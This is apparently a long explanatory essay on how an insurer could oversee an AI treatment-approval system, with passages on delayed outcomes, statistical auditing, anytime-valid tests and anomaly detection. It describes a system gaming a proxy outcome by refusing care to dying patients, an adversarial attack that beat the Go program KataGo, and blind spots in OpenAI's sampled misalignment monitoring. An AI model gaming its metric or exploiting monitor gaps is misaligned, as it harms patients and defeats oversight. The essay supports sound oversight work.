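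AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, with a margin of error that includes no fall. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those would be overdiagnosis.

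In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, since early treatment can cure such cancers. But the size of a tumour at diagnosis doesn't show how it would have developed if nobody had found it. Researchers could learn more by following both groups for many years to see whether the women without AI support eventually have as many cancers diagnosed, and how many women in each group die.

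A badly chosen outcome can reward bad decisions. Suppose the insurer scores its system by how many patients are readmitted to hospital within 30 days. A patient who dies at home isn't readmitted, so a refusal that killed her would improve the score.

### Refused treatments

When the treatment-approval system approves a treatment, the insurer can find out whether the patient got better. When it refuses one, the insurer can find out how the patient did without the treatment, but never whether it would have worked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the system's decisions determine which results can be observed. Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether the borrowers they turned away would have repaid.

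Suppose the system refuses 10,000 requests a year for a back-pain injection, and 6,000 of those patients recover anyway. If 6,000 would also have recovered with the injection, the refusals were right, but if 9,000 would have, the refusals prevented 3,000 recoveries. The insurer's records would be the same in both cases. Comparing refused patients with approved ones doesn't show which case is true, because the system approved the patients it predicted would benefit.

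One remedy is to approve some of the refused requests at random. The insurer picks 500 of the 10,000 refusals by lottery and pays for the injections. If 90% of those patients recover, compared with 60% of the other 9,500, the injection raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, give or take 3. The insurer then knows that its system has been refusing a treatment that works, without needing a doctor who could tell which refusals were wrong.

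If the system was right, the lottery led 500 people to have a needle put in their spine unnecessarily, at other customers' expense, and a few of them may have got an infection. An insurer could reasonably hold such a lottery for cheap, low-risk treatments if the patients consented and it stopped as soon as the answer was clear. It would be unethical to do this with heart surgery that the system had refused as too dangerous. Testing approvals in the same way would be even harder to defend, because it would mean refusing treatment to people whom the system has assessed as needing it.

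The lottery is also better at testing a policy than at finding rare mistakes. If 1 refusal in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 500 refusals to approve will include an average of 0.5 wrong ones.

An insurer can sometimes learn from existing differences among its reviewers. If it assigns doubtful refusals to them at random, and some reverse twice as many as others, it can compare how the patients of lenient and strict reviewers fare. Patients still receive only treatments that a doctor recommended. But the comparison covers only refusals on which the reviewers disagree, not those that all of them would uphold.

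### Results that arrive too late

A Go program builds up a record of wins and losses within hours. The MASAI trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and its interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. Developers may replace a system several times before its five-year relapse forecasts can be checked, in which case the record describes a system that nobody uses any more.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its result the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make. In medicine it can last years. Financial firms must also check and approve any change to their software, so six months or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it.

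While overseers wait for outcomes, they can watch indirect signs, such as a change in the kinds of cases coming in or in the scores a model gives them. Solozobov tested a combination of such signs on about 590,000 transactions, after altering the data to simulate different kinds of distribution shift and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The signs revealed the shift every time the mix of transactions changed, but never when the transactions looked the same and only their relation to fraud had changed. No method that uses only incoming cases could have detected this second kind of shift, because nothing in those cases was different.

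An overseer can also estimate a model's accuracy from its stated confidence. If the model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. Solozobov notes that this estimate tends to be too high after the relation between cases and answers has changed, which is when the overseer most needs an accurate one.

The insurer can shorten the wait by choosing an earlier outcome, but the earlier outcome is usually less important. It could ask patients about their pain six weeks after an injection instead of measuring how well they walk after five years. Some treatments that help at six weeks do nothing for walking at five years. Interval cancers are a similar compromise, since they appear sooner than deaths. Once the outcomes are known, statistical tests can show whether a rise in bad ones is more than chance would explain.

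### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to warn doctors when a patient's kidneys are about to fail. It issues 100 warnings, and 60 of these patients would have kidney failure if nobody acted. The doctors change the patients' drugs and fluids, which prevents 45 of the 60 failures. Only 15 patients have kidney failure, so counting failures makes 85 of the 100 warnings look false, although only 40 were. If the doctors had ignored every warning, the system would have looked four times as accurate, and 45 more patients would have had kidney failure.

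The reverse also happens. If a system predicts that a patient will die whatever anyone does, and doctors stop treatment because of the prediction, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct.

Treatment can distort a model's training as well. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. The ratings matched the records, but a hospital that used them to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

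A hospital can keep a new warning system from affecting the outcomes used to judge it by running it silently for a few months, recording its warnings without showing them to anyone. It can then compare the warnings with what happened under ordinary care. This is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the system works. Once there is good reason to think it does, keeping the warnings from doctors means letting some patients come to harm for the sake of a more accurate measurement. If the hospital shows doctors the warnings, it can record what they did after each one, but it will have to estimate what would have happened if they had done nothing.

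Bad luck also makes credit hard to assign. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 (31%). The other 82 showed nothing abnormal, even in hindsight. An overseer who counted every interval cancer as a reader's mistake would overcount mistakes by a factor of about three. The comparison in MASAI is safer because chance should have given both groups about the same number of cancers that no reader could have seen.

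### Doctors who did not learn from the results

Outcomes help only if someone draws the right conclusion from them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians immediate, relevant outcomes and found that most still believed the AI when those outcomes contradicted it.

The researchers recruited physicians online and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In both experiments, the labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118, the drug did not work, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end,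 the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug, share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug, average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug, average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices skewed the evidence they saw. With the useless drug, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover, which looked like success. She left only six or seven untreated, too few for her to notice that they recovered just as often. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it more highly. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since physicians who already believed in the drug would also have used it more.

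The useful drug's rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, but it was a mistake to think the drug worked better for the others. Physicians who liked AI in general, or who thought this AI was reliable, were no more likely to follow its labels when deciding whom to treat.

The setting was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and received no hint that the AI might be faulty. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been partly sensible, because doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But the physicians' belief in a useless drug is harder to excuse, since the labels indicated only that some patients would respond better than others.

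Much of this problem is easy to fix. An analyst who compared the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients would see at once that the drug did nothing. The insurer should therefore collect the results and make the comparison for doctors, rather than expect them to notice a faulty system from their own patients.

### A blind spot in a winning record

Go meets the four conditions about as well as any real activity can. Winning is what matters, every game has a result, the result comes quickly, and luck plays almost no part. The Go program KataGo had a superb record, yet Wang and colleagues built an attacking program that beat it in 97% of 1,000 games, even though human amateurs could beat that program.

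The researchers trained the attacker by repeatedly playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's neural network to predict replies to its moves, and its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game, but this worked only when KataGo looked few or no moves ahead. After the researchers blocked this attack with a simple rule, the next version found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

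KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99% for most of a typical losing game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

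KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to its training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. One was an arms race in which attacker and defender took turns to improve for nine rounds. The other was a new program built on a transformer, a different design of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. Each figure below is for an attacker that used some form of the ring:

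| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with further positions added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024), which combines the two network designs, also reports that the attack's average success rate fell sharply from about 70%. Even so, none of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested stopped a newly trained attacker. They also found a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

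A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many that attackers would always find another. The experiments so far fit the second possibility better, though Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. In the nine-round arms race, training the attackers to find weaknesses took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them.

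A long record of wins shows how well a program does in the kinds of game it has played. Ordinary opponents hardly ever build the positions that defeat KataGo, so this weakness barely affected its average. The insurer's average could hide a similar weakness. Suppose the system wrongly refuses all 200 requests a year from patients who have both epilepsy and a pacemaker. Added to the usual 1,000 errors, these would raise its error rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, yet all of those patients would go without treatment.

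Doctors learn which phrases get requests approved, and could unknowingly cause the system to misjudge many more cases, even though patients don't attack it as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. An insurer has to search for such weaknesses deliberately, for example by paying a team to write requests that the system will get wrong.

### Results or reasons

If a good record can hide a serious fault, an overseer might want to understand how a system reaches its decisions. But the history of medicine is a strong argument for caring more about tested results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Surgeons did great harm by acting on a plausible theory when they removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, believing this would stop the cancer coming back. They did so for a long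 time before clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. If an opaque medical system makes fewer mistakes than one that people can follow, choosing the more understandable system leads to avoidable deaths.

Some ethicists have called the preference for simpler systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends this preference. An earlier draft argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. Preference alone is a weak reason to accept worse results for patients. It is a stronger reason if doctors ignore a system they can't interpret, because the system's accuracy then doesn't help patients.

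The pneumonia network is a better argument for understanding a system. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but Caruana and colleagues still preferred a simpler model in which they could see and correct the rule about asthma. A defender of tested results can answer that the network correctly predicted deaths under the care patients were actually getting. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care without testing it for that purpose. But somebody had to notice that the two purposes differed before running the right test, and this was much easier to notice in a model that people could read.

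*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act on their own, but not for medical AI in general. The treatment-approval system refuses requests without asking a doctor, so the review's objection applies to it.

AI researchers have a similar disagreement about training. Developers using outcome supervision reward a system for good results, while those using process supervision judge whether each step is sensible. For example, a system that advises whether iron supplements would help a patient might list the relevant trials, assess the quality of each and combine their results, and a person could check every stage.

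The main argument for supervising a system's process is that the results of many important decisions are too slow or too expensive to collect. For example, nobody can train a system on the results of thousands of completed fifty-year policies. People can more easily give feedback on short steps, and it may be possible to divide a long task into many of them. Supporters also worry that training hard on a measured outcome teaches a system to improve the measurement instead of the thing it stands for. For instance, a system rewarded for reducing hospital readmissions could learn to refuse treatment to dying patients.

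Critics reply that process supervision may not compete with training on outcomes. In computer vision and language, systems trained as a whole on results have repeatedly beaten systems built from separate, understandable parts, so developers would be under pressure to give up that structure for better performance. A design with thousands of sensible-looking steps can also be harder to predict than a system trained towards one known target. Process supervision also requires overseers who know what a good step looks like, and it is doubtful that they would know when the system is better at the task than they are.

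In Go, outcomes have both corrected human judgment and hidden mistakes. Strong programs often invade a corner early in the game, in a way that teachers used to discourage. A reviewer checking each move against accepted theory would have marked this as a mistake, and only the win record showed that it wasn't. Professionals now do the same. But KataGo also lets opponents capture a ring of its stones, a mistake that people can easily learn to recognise but that went unnoticed through years of winning games. Someone reviewing the moves in such a game could have caught it.

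The insurer can use both approaches, depending on the case. It handles thousands of back-pain requests a year and can see results within weeks, so it should trust the recovery rates over a reviewer's opinion of the system's reasoning. If it gets three requests a year for a rare metabolic disease, it will never have enough outcomes to judge the system by, so a specialist will have to read the system's reasons.

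## Auditing performance continuously

The insurer can learn how often its system errs without waiting for outcomes, by paying specialists to check some of each month's rulings thoroughly. Specialists are slow and expensive, so in a performance audit the insurer has to draw a conclusion about a million rulings from a few thousand, nearly all of which turn out to be correct.

### One audit, step by step

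The insurer starts by writing down what counts as an error. A workable rule might count a ruling as an error if at least two of three specialists, reading only what was in the file on the day of the ruling, would have decided the other way. The rule has to stay the same from one audit to the next.

A computer then draws 10,000 rulings at random from the full list. The list has to be complete. If it leaves out cases under appeal, for example, it probably leaves out a lot of errors.

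The specialists judge each case without seeing the system's ruling, since people tend to follow it, and without knowing what happened to the patient. They also count the files they can't judge. Suppose they find ten errors, but another 300 files have pages missing. If one in thirty of those rulings was also an error, the true count is 20.

If all the files are usable, ten errors in 10,000 rulings give an estimated rate of 1 per 1,000, but the sample could easily have contained six or fifteen errors by chance. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this with a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 audits out of 100. Here the range is about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000, or between 480 and 1,840 errors a year, provided the specialists make no mistakes.

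The width of the interval depends mainly on how many errors the specialists find. To know the rate to within 20%, they would need to find about 100 errors, which means checking about 100,000 files.

Detecting a change in the error rate also requires checking many rulings. Suppose the insurer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000. It would need to check about 8,500 rulings and raise the alarm at 14 or more errors. It would expect 8.5 errors at the old rate and reach the threshold about 5% of the time, compared with 17 errors and about 80% of the time at the doubled rate. To detect a rise of only a fifth with the same reliability, it would have to check about 165,000 rulings.

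If a specialist panel spent a day on each file, 8,500 files would keep about 40 panels busy for a year. Few insurers would pay for that, so auditors look for ways to learn more from each file they check.

### Checking more where mistakes cost most

A simple random sample is as likely to include a given ruling on a dental crown as one on a liver transplant. Suppose 100,000 of the insurer's requests each year are for cancer drugs, transplants and other treatments where a wrong refusal could kill. A random sample of 10,000 rulings would include about 1,000 of these. The insurer might prefer to check 5,000 of them, along with 5,000 of the other 900,000.

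Suppose the specialists find 14 errors among the high-stakes rulings and four among the rest. That makes 18 errors in 10,000 files, or 1.8 per 1,000, which is nearly twice the true rate because the audit looked hardest where errors were most common. The auditor can undo this bias by giving each error a weight:

estimated number of errors = sum, over the errors found, of 1 ÷ (the chance that the audit would pick that ruling)

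Each high-stakes ruling had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each error found there counts as 20. Each of the others had a 1 in 180 chance, so each error found among them counts as 180. The estimate is 14 × 20 + 4 × 180 = 1,000 errors a year, which is correct.

The insurer now has 14 high-stakes errors to study, when a simple random sample would have found about three. However, its estimate of the overall error rate is slightly less precise. One more error among the ordinary rulings would have added 180 to the estimated total, and the margin of error grows from about 620 errors to about 720. This trade-off seems worthwhile if the high-stakes errors do most of the harm.

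### Checking rulings that nobody flagged

The weights work only if every ruling has some chance of selection. If an insurer's specialists check only flagged rulings, the other 979,420 have no chance, so the insurer's estimate leaves out the 400 errors that reviewers missed.

If the specialists also check 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged rulings, they should find about four errors. Each represents about 98 errors among all the unflagged rulings, so the insurer would estimate that reviewers missed about 400 errors and catch 60%. An estimate based on only four errors is very uncertain. The reviewers could have missed anywhere from about 110 to 1,000 errors, which puts their catch rate between 37% and 85%.

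Planting 200 errors gave a much narrower range, from 53% to 67%, for far less work. But a sample of unflagged rulings contains real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. An insurer could sensibly do both and investigate if the two estimates clearly disagree.

OpenAI takes such a sample when it monitors its own models. It is looking for misconduct more than honest error, but the sampling problem is the same. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of checks, starting with a lightweight automatic screen. According to NDTV Profit, a random 5% of the activity that passes the screen goes to the next layer, where an AI model reviews it. OpenAI is still working out whether the screen catches unfamiliar kinds of failure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. Some activity, including the training runs of its most advanced models, skips the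 screen and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

If the screen always misses a certain kind of failure, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one case after 20 have occurred, and a 95% chance after about 60. The delay matters little for common failures, but OpenAI acknowledges that rare ones may take prolonged observation to detect. The AI reviewer also has to recognise the failure, so the sample can't reveal failures that both the screen and the reviewer miss.

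### Using an AI grader to stretch the sample

An AI grader can read all 1,000,000 files, but its error count can't be trusted. Specialists can be trusted more, but have time for only a small sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The AI grades everything, the specialists check a random sample, and the difference between their verdicts on that sample corrects the AI's overall figure:

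estimated rate = AI's rate on all cases + (specialists' rate on the sample − AI's rate on the sample)

Suppose the insurer's system also writes a summary of each patient's file, and many summaries leave out something important. An AI grader marks 12% of all the summaries as faulty. Specialists check a random sample of 1,000 summaries and find 100 faulty, or 10%. The grader had marked 125 of the same 1,000, or 12.5%, so it overstates the rate by about 2.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12 − 2.5 = 9.5%.

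The insurer doesn't need to know the AI grader's catch rate or false-alarm rate, because the sample measures their combined effect directly. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise, but not consistently too high or too low.

The benefit comes from agreement between the AI and the specialists. If both marked the same 85 summaries as faulty, they disagreed about only 55 of the 1,000. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the specialists' sample alone. Without the AI, the specialists would have had to check about 1,650 summaries to get that precision.

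The same method can fail badly when errors are rare. Suppose the AI grades the insurer's rulings, with the 60% catch rate and 2% false-alarm rate of the human reviewers. In a sample of 10,000 rulings, it would raise about 200 false alarms, and that number would vary by chance far more than the number of real errors, which is about ten. The correction would add this variation to the estimate. A weight on the AI's verdicts limits the damage. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, a weight of 0 ignores the AI, and the auditor can estimate the best value from earlier data. This table shows the results when specialists check 10,000 rulings:

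| AI grader | Margin of error with a weight of 1 | Margin of error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 620 errors a year | 620 errors a year |
| Catches 60%, 2% false alarms | 2,770 | 610 |
| Catches 60%, 0.1% false alarms | 730 | 550 |
| Catches 80%, 0.02% false alarms | 390 | 370 |

A grader that is no better than the reviewers is therefore almost useless here, even with the best weight. The insurer would need a grader that hardly ever marks a correct ruling as wrong.

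### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Suppose the insurer tests each month's audit sample for a rise in errors, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year in which the error rate stays the same, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Pooling all the results so far doesn't solve this. The running error rate drifts up and down by chance, so an auditor who checks it after every file will eventually see it at a high point. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who watches an ordinary test continuously is certain to get a false alarm in the end. The 5% applies to a single look at a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance.

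The insurer could look only once a year, but then an error rate that doubled in January might go unnoticed until December. It could instead demand much stronger evidence at each monthly look, which works if it decides on the number of looks beforehand. Auditors often don't know that number, because they may want to stop early when the results look bad or check another thousand files when they are unclear.

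### Betting against an acceptable error rate

An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how often the auditor checks the results or when she stops. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the system is acceptable.

Suppose an error rate of 1 per 1,000 or less is acceptable, and the insurer wants to know if it reaches 2 per 1,000. The gambler starts with €1 of pretend money and stakes all of it on every ruling the specialists check. The payouts come from comparing the two rates:

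after an error, multiply the money by 0.002 ÷ 0.001 = 2

after a correct ruling, multiply the money by 0.998 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.999

The gambler's money doubles with each error and shrinks by about a tenth of a percent with each correct ruling. If the true error rate is exactly 1 per 1,000, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998 ÷ 0.999) = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the rate is higher than 1 per 1,000.

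The insurer raises the alarm if the money ever reaches €20. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at €20 would finish with more than €1 on average, which can't happen in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole test, however often the insurer checks.

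Here is how the bet might go over five monthly audits of 2,000 rulings each:

| Audit | Errors found | Money multiplied by | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.54 | €0.54 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.08 | €0.59 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.34 | €2.54 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.17 | €5.51 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.34 | €23.90 |

Although no single month's results were alarming, the insurer can raise the alarm after the fifth audit, having found a total of 19 errors in 10,000 rulings.

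If the error rate is 2 per 1,000 from the start, this test needs about 8,500 rulings on average, roughly as many as the test with a fixed sample size. It needs far fewer when the error rate is higher than expected. At 5 errors per 1,000, it raises the alarm after about 1,300 rulings on average, so the insurer can act without checking the other 7,200.

A long quiet period makes the gambler slow to detect a later rise in errors. After ten months at 1 error per 1,000, with 2,000 rulings checked each month, the initial €1 will typically have shrunk to about a fifth of a cent. If the error rate then doubles, the test will need about 24,000 more rulings to raise the alarm, including about 16,000 just to get back to €1.

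Zhou and colleagues use an old remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which spreads the money over many possible starting dates. The gambler could divide the €1 into twelve equal shares and begin betting with one each month. The share that starts when the system gets worse has no losses to recover. To reach €20 by itself, it has to grow 240-fold, which takes about 15,000 rulings. This is still slow, but far fewer than 24,000.

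### Testing bets with an AI grader

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines an AI grader with an anytime-valid test. The researchers first estimated the system's error rate under normal conditions. During use, they calculated a lower limit on its average error rate since launch, and raised the alarm when that limit exceeded the highest plausible normal rate plus a tolerance. At each step, the monitor received one case with the correct answer and 15 that only an AI had graded. The researchers used data from the previous 60 steps to decide how much weight to give the AI's verdicts, because using only earlier data keeps the estimate unbiased.

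In one experiment, a model classified photographs while the researchers gradually added visual noise. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a method that used only the correct answers. A third method, which used no correct answers, never raised the alarm.

In another experiment, a small language model answered questions from several standard tests, and the researchers added harder ones from step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with AI grading and 530 without it. The alarm came earlier with better graders, at step 509 on average with the weakest of the five compared and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

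These gains are modest. In the experiment with questions, AI grading shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. Most experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high when an alarm might lead to retraining or replacing the AI. In a separate check, the false alarm rate stayed below a 15% limit.

Errors were also much more common in the experiments than at the insurer. The monitor detected the change after a few hundred correct answers, but at the insurer's rate of 1 error per 1,000, a few hundred checked rulings would usually contain no errors.

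The average Zhang and colleagues chose makes sudden problems harder to see. If the insurer's system made 1 error per 1,000 for eleven months and 5 per 1,000 in the twelfth, its average for the year would be only 1.33 per 1,000. They say they were looking for lasting deterioration, and that other methods test the current rate directly. An insurer that cares about one very bad month should use one of those methods or restart the average regularly.

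### Looking for weak spots

A random audit estimates the average error rate, but the average can hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. An auditor who suspects that rulings on kidney patients are worse might check 20 of those rulings, find three errors and decide to check more. Ordinary statistical methods don't account for this, because she chose the cases and the sample size after seeing some of the results.

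The betting approach can test a claim that the system meets some standard for every large group. If the claim is true, no group offers the gambler an advantage, so she can switch groups as often as she likes, as long as she places each bet before learning the answer.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to an AI system that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had already checked its output for 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system's output matched their judgments 88% of the time, but accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The researchers tested whether accuracy was below 83% for any group that made up at least 5% of cases. Their automatic auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned from each result to predict where the system was likely to fail, and it concentrated its checks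 on the weakest categories.

A small sample is enough to detect a large gap in accuracy. If a gambler bets that accuracy in the worst category is 58% instead of 83%, each error multiplies her money by about 2.5 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7. If accuracy really is 58%, she needs about 20 cases on average to reach €20. She needs more cases if she doesn't already suspect a particular category.

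The researchers also simulated a system that answered science questions but was weak in chemistry. The version of the test that adapted its bets and spread them over possible starting points found the weakness most often. An auditor who knew where to look could finish with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

Zhou and colleagues ran a second bet alongside the first, against the claim that the auditor would find a weak group. Winning it means the system has passed this particular audit. The second bet can't begin until the auditor has checked an agreed number of cases, because until then she might still be learning where to look. In the simulation, auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weakness. A pass is therefore only as reliable as the auditor's search, and they warn against reading more into it.

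The size of the group matters too. The 200 patients with both epilepsy and a pacemaker, whom the system wrongly refuses, account for 1 request in 5,000. A search for groups that make up at least 5% of cases isn't designed to find a group this small. The insurer could search for smaller groups, but it would need a better idea of where to look or many more files.

An audit that concentrates on weak spots can't estimate the average error rate, because nobody knows how likely each ruling was to be selected. The insurer would need a separate random sample for that.

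### When the answers arrive late

A test can't use a ruling as evidence until someone knows whether it was right. If outcomes took six months to appear and the error rate rose from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, the system would make about 500 extra errors before the first evidence of the increase appeared.

Answers that arrive at different speeds can cause false alarms, though lateness alone doesn't. Patients whom the system wrongly refused may complain within a week, while the insurer takes three months to confirm correct rulings. Suppose the system makes five errors in 5,000 audited rulings, which is the acceptable rate, and all five patients complain before the insurer has confirmed any of the other rulings. The gambler doubles the money five times, reaches €32 and sets off the alarm. If the 4,995 correct rulings had counted too, the money would have fallen to about 22 cents.

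The opposite can happen when specialists check the files. If they settle easy cases quickly and argue for weeks about difficult ones, the early results will probably contain too few errors, and the test will look reassuring for too long.

The insurer can avoid both problems by giving every audited ruling the same waiting time. If each ruling enters the test exactly 90 days after the decision, errors and correct rulings made on the same day enter together. The insurer can still investigate each complaint and correct the patient's ruling at once, as long as it keeps the complaint out of the test until day 90. If it still doesn't know by then whether some rulings were correct, it has to find out or allow for the possibility that they are errors.

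### Monitoring in practice

Organisations that run AI systems are often still settling more basic questions. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

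Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. Some didn't know what their organisation would do if monitoring found something unusual. One called measuring uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored", which suggests that many organisations would report the insurer's ten errors as 1 per 1,000 without the interval. Others were unsure how to combine human checking with AI grading as systems grow.

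Continuous auditing also faces practical obstacles. Monitoring requires money and trained staff, which a company may be reluctant to commit while its competitors are releasing products quickly. Checking records thoroughly can also expose private information. The insurer can't avoid this, because specialists have to read a patient's file to judge a ruling. Companies that build products on another company's model may be unable to see the data or the model's workings.

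Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published examples, so their report can't show how common each problem is. They also found that many measures depend on the use, which makes it difficult to set a single standard. A standard could still require a random sample, an interval and a written plan for responding to an alarm, since none of these depends on what the system does.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, collecting and analysing performance data according to a written plan. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as assessing whether someone should get a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

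The treatment-approval system may not count as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risks in health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about who is entitled to healthcare. A private insurer's ruling on a single treatment doesn't clearly fit either description. Even for systems that are clearly covered, Article 72 doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so one provider could plan to check 10,000 random decisions a year while another relies largely on complaints.

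## Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection avoids most of the work of auditing a sample, which requires someone to work out the right answer for every case in it. An overseer collects past cases, chooses a measure of how strange a case is, and looks for new cases that are stranger than nearly all the old ones. A computer does the comparing, so the insurer could check all 1,000,000 rulings on the day the system makes them.

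Anomaly detection finds unusual cases, which may or may not be errors. An insurer whose AI system rules on drug requests can look for unusual inputs, such as a request for a drug that no doctor has asked for before. It can look for unusual outputs, such as refusing insulin to a diabetic, which the system has almost never done. It can also look for unusual activity inside the system's neural network, because the network may reach an ordinary-looking ruling in an unusual way.

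### From a score to a p-value

The overseer first needs a score for how unusual each request is. One simple score is the distance to the nearest match. The computer finds the most similar request in a library of old ones and measures how much the two differ in patient age, diagnosis, test results and treatment. A request for a common operation has a close match, so it scores low.

A score of 7.2 means little by itself, so the computer compares it with the scores of past cases. The result is a conformal p-value:

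p-value = (1 + number of past cases at least as strange) ÷ (1 + number of past cases)

Suppose the insurer has scored 9,999 past requests, and four of them are at least as strange as the new one. The p-value is 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005. If the insurer flags every request with a p-value of 0.001 or less, it flags this one.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies how to use such p-values to decide whether a new case comes from the same source as a reference set. If the new request does, it is equally likely to take any rank when the computer sorts all 10,000 requests by strangeness, so its chance of being among the ten strangest is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001. This holds for any distribution of scores, so the insurer doesn't have to assume a bell curve. The 1s in the formula count the new request. Without them, a request stranger than every past one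 would have a p-value of zero, which would wrongly imply that chance could never produce it.

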